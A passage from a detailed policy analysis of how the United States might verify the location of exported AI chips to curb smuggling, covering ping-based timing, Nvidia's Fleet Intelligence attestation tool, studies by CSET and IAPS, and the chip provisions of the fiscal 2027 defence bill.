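maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there.

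The chip could still be in Singapore, Johor, Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra. More landmarks would narrow this down. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 1.5 milliseconds, the chip would be within 150 km of that city, which would rule out Singapore, about 300 km away.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because cables do not run in straight lines and busy networks delay messages. A chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to answer, which would allow any distance up to 3,000 km, far enough to include Shenzhen. The landmark therefore repeats the test and uses the fastest reply. An honest owner with a decent connection should eventually produce a fast reply, whereas a smuggler in Shenzhen cannot get below 26 milliseconds over fibre, however often the landmark tries. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond,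 but even at that speed a 6-millisecond reply would put the chip within 900 km.

The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the measured delay. If signing takes 40 milliseconds, a chip in the same building as the landmark could appear to be 4,000 km away. The operator has to know the shortest time that chip model needs to sign, and subtract it from the measurement.

The test is hardest to pass near a border. A chip in Hanoi, about 140 km from China, would have to respond to a landmark in the city in under 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it was not across the border. A chip in Johor, thousands of kilometres from China, could respond much more slowly and still pass.

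*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country from the harder task of finding it anywhere in the world. IAPS thinks methods based on signal timing are probably good enough to start using for the easier task. It puts their precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is more precise, at 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and someone with about $200 of equipment can fake them.

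### What the timing assumes and cannot show

The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Using an ordinary computer in Singapore to relay the landmark's messages to a chip in Shenzhen would not help a smuggler, because the signature would still have to come from Shenzhen. But if the smuggler copied the key onto the Singapore computer, that computer could sign at once and the chip would appear to be in Singapore.

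In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and did so with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. A working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, including some that had aged or run hot for years.

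The landmark must also report true times and be where it is supposed to be. An intruder who controlled it could make it report 6 milliseconds for any chip. If someone secretly moved it to Shenzhen, chips there would appear to be in Singapore. Landmarks can check one another's positions with the same timing method, so moving just one would be hard to hide.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond. Avellar notes that timing therefore gives little information during shipping and storage. A smuggler can exploit this by keeping chips offline or blocking the landmark's messages. The system works only if owners are required to make their chips respond and someone follows up when they don't.

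Some chips belonging to honest owners would also stop responding, because hardware breaks. If 0.5 per cent of a million chips stopped responding in a month, BIS would have 5,000 to account for. A visit would be justified if all 5,000 were at one small company, but ten at each of 500 data centres would look like ordinary breakdowns.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. To enforce the November 2026 limits on remote access, BIS still has to rely on customer records and what the data centre's operator knows about its customers.

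### CSET's comparison of methods

The most detailed comparison so far comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote *Tracking AI Chips*. In an interview with Feldgoise about the findings, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, gives the study's four criteria. A method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET judged that only physical inspections and ping-based verification meet all four. The weaknesses in this table come partly from IAPS and Avellar:

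| Method | Main weakness | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Takes a lot of labour | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | A chip that arrives by post could have come from anywhere | No |
| Video inspection | The owner can stage or fake the scene | No |
| Inventory software | The owner may control what it records | No |
| GPS | Easy to fake, and signals may not reach indoors | No |
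| Position worked out from nearby networks | Relies on insecure public systems | No |
| Ping-based verification | Gives only an approximate location | Yes |

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

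This is plausible because most of the cost of a ping system is in setting it up. Once the landmarks are running, testing a chip every day costs little more than testing it once a year, while an inspector must be paid for every visit. But the 10 million scenarios all come from one model, so they are not independent evidence. If that model underestimates how easily smugglers can extract keys or keep chips offline, the results could all be wrong in the same direction.

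The cost of a real system is also uncertain. IAPS estimated that setting one up and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. According to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET puts the number of landmark servers at between 39 and 500. A million dollars would provide about $25,600 per server for 39 servers but $2,000 per server for 500, which seems very little for machines that have to withstand attacks for several years.

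Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based verification has "serious limitations". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a Tech Times report, says CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. If a licence named one building in Johor, the owner could move the chips to another nearby, and perhaps across the strait to Singapore, without the ping times revealing the move. Well-resourced adversaries might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

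CSET expects tracking to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it altogether. Feldgoise said the amount of smuggling this would deter is "unknowable". CSET recommends letting companies start with any method that meets the four criteria, and using physical inspections to follow up. Avellar similarly suggests using timing to find anomalies, then checking them by video or sending an inspector. BIS's few officers could then spend their time on sites where chips had stopped responding or seemed to have moved.

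### Is tracking feasible and safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the proposed tracking law in March 2026. It called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The requirements are untested in the sense that nobody has run a compulsory system across millions of chips with owners who want to cheat. The claim that they may be infeasible is harder to defend, because *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report from December 2025, says Nvidia had already privately demonstrated a version of the technology, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

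Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. The need for context is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a much weaker reason not to check whether a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore is still there.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, is more concerned about hackers. Modern AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that protects data even if someone has taken over the rest of the computer. It also holds the keys that prove the chip's identity, so a tracking system would probably use it. R Street argues that connecting this area to a network would defeat its purpose by exposing it to new attacks. Attackers could also target the landmarks by flooding them with traffic or interfering with message times.

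CSET considered three ways of adding the signing function, which R Street summarises:

| Where the signing function goes | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Cheapest | Least secure |
| Firmware, the chip's built-in low-level software | Can be added to existing chips and is more secure than ordinary software | Changes code that the chip's security depends on |
| Hardware | Most secure | Cannot cover chips already sold |

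CSET recommends firmware, which R Street calls the least bad choice rather than a good one.

A chip could report its location without giving its trusted area its own network connection. Nvidia's chips already produce signed evidence about themselves, which software on the host computer sends over the internet for checking, and a location reply could travel the same way. R Street therefore goes too far in claiming that a network path would defeat the trusted area's purpose. Its warning is still a reason for careful testing, since a faulty update could affect every chip that installs it.

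An attack on the landmarks would also do limited damage. Flooding them with traffic would delay or block replies, leaving BIS with less information, but it could not make a chip in Shenzhen reply to a landmark in Singapore within 6 milliseconds. R Street makes a stronger point when it warns that smugglers could put chips where the location estimates are ambiguous, such as near Vietnam's border with China.

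The Chinese government objects to any tracking. American proposals to put tracking and positioning functions in exported chips prompted it to summon Nvidia over backdoors in 2025. A week later Nvidia published a blog post in English and Chinese saying that adding backdoors or kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) would be a "gift" to hackers, according to the Taipei Times (2025). When discussing its own tracking software, Nvidia told Wccftech that neither it nor anyone else could remotely disable its processors.

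Supporters of tracking reply that a location test is not a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that backs the proposed law, says the software would be transparent and under the owner's control, and would reveal a location only to within about 50 miles. It also says the bill prohibits kill switches, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring one, which is weaker than a prohibition.

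IAPS describes location verification as a way for chip owners to make claims that others can check, rather than a way to spy on them. But it also discusses later systems that would let regulators lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that location checks are the first step towards such systems. The hidden trackers in server shipments have probably added to that worry. For this reason, CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology, and whether they can replace enforcement by officials.

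An open design would answer part of the objection. If outside experts could inspect the signing code, and the owner could see every message it sent, an undisclosed function would be much harder to hide. Buyers would still have to trust the underlying hardware, as they do now.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres find overheating, errors and wasted power. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026 and is free. Customers install a small program on their servers, and the program sends information about the processors to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

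The security part of the tool uses attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of its identity and condition. According to Nvidia, the tool collects measurements from the processor, which signs them using a certificate stored on the chip. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or fail. The tool runs this check daily or whenever the customer asks. A dummy server would fail because it has no genuine processor to sign the measurements.

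Attestation shows that a processor is genuine, but not where it is. To check location, Nvidia's software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to the Reuters report. Nvidia's technical description covers the signed checks in some detail but does not explain how they combine with the timing. The method gives a strong guarantee of the chip's location only if the software times the signed reply itself. If it times one message and the chip signs another, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the timed message while the chip in Shenzhen signs the other.

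Attestation also works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without the signed proof. Attestation therefore doesn't cover the H200s that BIS has approved for China, and the system doesn't support AMD's chips at all. If the tool had existed at the time, attestation could have covered the B200s in the Supermicro case, which Epoch AI estimates were about half of the chips, but not the H200s.

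On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI processors, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to confirm that its products were where they should be.

The tool covered just over 100,000 processors at that point, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported by November 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start, which models it will cover or what will happen to a company that refuses. It is also unclear whether BIS will see any of the data outside an audit.

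The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, but it might not cover Company-1, which allegedly ordered Supermicro's servers as if for its own use. It exempts American neoclouds and apparently also foreign companies that buy servers directly for their own businesses. Smugglers would therefore have a clear reason to use an exempt company as a front.

Nvidia is well placed to run the system because it designs the chips, writes the firmware and can refuse to sell to a customer whose chips go missing. But Nvidia would then operate the trusted server even though finding a missing chip may mean losing a good customer. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some of the landmarks itself, or by requiring Nvidia to report every large group of chips that stops responding.

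The software is free for legitimate buyers, but they have to install it, keep it running and explain any gaps. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said customers there who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rules, but the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. That exchange would be fair to honest buyers, but BIS has not said that using the tool will speed up a licence.

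Nvidia may have been more confident about tracking in private than its industry association was in public. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026).

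Foster wants the bill to pass, and a remark in a meeting is weaker evidence than an engineering assessment. The remark could have referred to new chips rather than the many already in use. Still, the account fits the private demonstrations that Reuters reported in 2025. Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

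## The chip provisions of the 2027 US defence bill

Nvidia can drop any requirement that its customers use tracking software. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory by law for every company that exports advanced AI chips. It is part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, as is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of the most powerful chips to China. As of 9 December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed the final bill.

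### Where the bill stands

On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the final text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it is more than 4,000 pages long and that the House could vote on it the same week. The Senate must also pass it before it goes to the president.

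Congress has passed a defence authorization every year for more than 50 years, so the bill will probably become law. But the House passed an earlier version in July by only 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. The chip measures could therefore fail over issues unrelated to chips.

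Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang's public hearing took place the same day. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) says criticism of Huang persuaded lawmakers to back bills they had been working on for months. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

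A third measure, the MATCH Act, would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China and give them 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. The House bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before its export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

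In July 2025 two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They wanted a review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By the end of August, a new draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had extended the deadline to a year.

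The committee approved a longer version in March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0. In June Huizenga submitted another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the defence bill.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same kind of mechanism, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
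| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce must include a reporting duty in its rule | Commerce may include one |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with this, and the June text begins with a study of feasibility and cost much like the one the industry had asked for. But the Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill in March 2026, despite the longer deadline.

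The change to the reporting duty matters most for enforcement. Under the 2025 version, a licence holder had to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering. The later versions would also require a report when a chip stops responding and its owner has had a reasonable time to repair the fault. This trigger is better because smugglers can keep chips offline. But under the June text, Commerce could leave out the reporting duty.

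### Which chips and which checks

According to Faisal (2026), the version of the must-pass defence bill that negotiators agreed in December requires location tracking or inventory monitoring. The June text offered the same choice of methods, although negotiators may have changed other details.

The June text covers chips and servers classified under 3A090 or 4A090, along with some related and similar products. It exempts central processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more would therefore not need tracking, though they would still need a licence for China.

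The requirement applies to exports to every foreign country, including allies whose buyers need no licence. For example, it would cover H200s that a German bank bought for a data centre in Frankfurt. Chips already abroad apparently would not be covered unless someone reexported or transferred them, so most of the servers now in Malaysia could remain uncovered for years.

Commerce could accept any of four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

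| Mechanism | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Periodic checks at the buyer's approved site | A dishonest owner can prepare for them |
| Attestation | A trusted company periodically certifies that it can account for every chip | The company relies on its own records |
| Ping-based location verification | A trusted server times the chip's replies | The chip has to be online |
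| Another method | Anything that gives the commerce secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | The secretary decides how much evidence is enough |

In the Supermicro case, dummy servers might have passed an inventory, but they could not have sent signed replies to a landmark server. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text would not guarantee that, because Commerce could accept inventories instead.

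Attestation suits large American cloud companies, which would have to show that they keep continuous control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. The secretary could also accept attestations from other "reliable" companies, but the text describes the control test only for American ones, so a British or Malaysian operator might not be able to use this option.

### The deadlines

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the June text would produce this timetable:

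| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2027 | Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress |
| 16 September 2027 | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 20 December 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 20 December 2028 | Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| December 2030 | Last date for Commerce to require stronger mechanisms from that assessment |

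The 2025 version would have made location verification compulsory by 18 June 2027. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, considers the new timetable far too slow because improved mechanisms could take about four years. The dates do allow that long, but they are deadlines, and Commerce could act sooner.

Moving faster would also have drawbacks. Commerce would have just 95 days between its proposed and final rules to read comments and make changes. The final rule and compliance are due by the same date, so exporters could have no time to prepare if Commerce used the full year. Transformer reports that some critics thought even the original 180 days unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. But the June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. IAPS estimated that systematic tracking could take as little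 as six months to introduce.

The first rule may rely only on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in use, so the industry would struggle to argue that no technique was feasible, at least for Blackwell chips. Better methods invented in 2027 might have to wait for the later assessments.

### What the commerce secretary could decide

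Besides choosing the mechanisms, the secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A university in Japan might need only an annual inventory, while a new cloud company in Malaysia might have to answer pings every day. This flexibility could save low-risk buyers some money, but it could also let political favour influence the checks.

The secretary could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The 2025 version would have let Commerce demand the necessary information from licence holders. The June text would extend that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, including the resellers and freight companies that smugglers often use.

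A register could supply the record of arriving chips that Malaysian customs lacks. Rehman makes a good argument that it should be compulsory, because a location check is much more useful if officials know where the chip is supposed to be. But BIS auditors found that the bureau's case system could not flag overdue inspections, and the June text provides no extra money to build or run a register covering millions of chips.

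The secretary could waive any requirement after finding that it unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. The secretary would also have to find that other export control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the system. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation. A waiver would be hard to justify while Huawei has few chips to export, but easier if its production grows.

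### The AI Overwatch Act and sales to China

Representative Brian Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* in December 2025. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* on 30 April 2026, with Warren and Cotton among the sponsors. Mast's version for the defence bill, a separate U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would treat chips for China as follows:

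| Data-centre chip | TPP | Treatment in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | Barred |
| A chip with the H200's performance, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | About 15,830 | Barred |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,830 | Licence, after Congress has had time to review it |
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | The same, because of its fast memory |

The ban in the second row would stop Nvidia from designing a new data-centre chip for China to fit just under the current TPP ceiling of 21,000. A new chip as weak as the H20 would escape the ban but would still need a licence that Congress could review first.

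The June text set no end date for the ban. In the December bill it lasts at least 18 months, so it could expire in mid-2028. The law would change little at first because BIS already bars sales of Blackwell chips to China. It would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy, as the administration did for the H20 and H200. Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China, Faisal reports, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter.

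For chips below the ban, Congress would have 30 days to review a licence before BIS could issue it. Under Mast's June text, BIS would have to give two committees the application, the buyer's name, the quantity and the conditions. It would also have to certify that it had verifiable ways to ensure the buyer would not support China's military, even indirectly. BIS would find that hard to certify for Tencent or Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

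To block a sale, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In practice, the review would give Congress more power to expose a sale than to stop it. That would still be a change, because in November Mast had to use a special legal power to publish records of licences that BIS had approved months earlier.

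Mast's June text would also cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers and freeze new ones until 14 days after Commerce sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text set no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could end the freeze quickly or prolong it. If the final bill keeps the cancellation, it could undo approvals for nearly 880,000 chips and leave the H200s in Hong Kong stranded there.

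The December bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. BIS introduced a version of this control in November without treating the chip rental itself as an export. A law would be harder for a later administration to withdraw, and could give BIS a firmer legal basis if a cloud company challenged its rule.

### Would tracked chips be easier to buy?

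Supporters of tracking have offered foreign buyers the prospect of easier access to chips in return. The House's 2025 version of the Chip Security Act said that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and bring more partners "streamlined and larger shipments". This reasoning is sound, since BIS now requires licences for Malaysia largely because it cannot tell where chips go after delivery. If BIS could regularly confirm that chips were still in Johor, it would have less reason to delay sales.

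The Malaysian company in the earlier example pays about $667,000 in interest for each month its $100 million building stands empty. A licence that arrived three months sooner would save it about $2 million, probably far more than the cost of answering pings.

Neither the 2025 version nor the June text provides that relief. Both only call for Commerce to report "any recommendations" for more flexibility, so Commerce could recommend nothing. Foreign buyers would have to accept the checks first and hope for easier licences later. BIS could itself promise faster licence decisions for tracked chips, but tracking would not settle every concern, because a banned customer in China could still use a chip in Johor remotely.

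The relief in Mast's June text is for American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to most countries without a licence as long as it kept ownership and control of them. It would have to meet security and customer-screening standards, undergo annual audits or provide attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners from China and other countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company.

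These conditions are stricter than those in BIS's November rule, which exempts buyers in Malaysia and four other countries if their parent company is American. The new exemption would be most useful in countries the November rule does not cover, such as Saudi Arabia, where Amazon could install chips without a licence if it qualified, while Humain would still have to apply for one.

Mast's text only directs BIS to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allied companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* quotes Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the original bill for "faster exports to trusted allies". Under the June text, an ally might get American-owned data centres sooner, but its own companies would have no new right to buy chips.

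### Cost and buyers' trust

IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Spread over a million chips, that is at most $12.50 a chip each year. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests that the cost could be lower. Data centres would bear most of the expense, as they would have to install the software, investigate chips that do not respond and perhaps host auditors.

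Lost sales could cost American companies more. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips, and Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them to the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Huizenga's June text removes one cause for suspicion by dropping his 2025 version's requirement that Commerce study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf may still resent having to prove where their chips are, especially if they don't get easier licensing in return.

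### Predictable inspections

The June text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Commerce could fix this weakness by requiring random visits in its regulations, since the word "periodic" does not rule them out.

### A single vote on the whole package

The full House has never voted on the Chip Security Act by itself. Members must now accept or reject it along with military spending, water projects and a ban on Chinese cars, possibly within days of receiving the final text. They will have little chance to ask why the reporting duty became optional or why tracking a chip does not make it easier to license.

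The measure has had some scrutiny, since it has been public for 19 months and passed its committee unanimously. A separate vote would also have given Nvidia another chance to lobby against it. But the June text leaves so much to Commerce that even a careful debate in Congress could not have settled how the checks would work. Foreign buyers, who have no vote in Congress, would have their best chance to influence the checks when Commerce asked for comments on its proposed rule.
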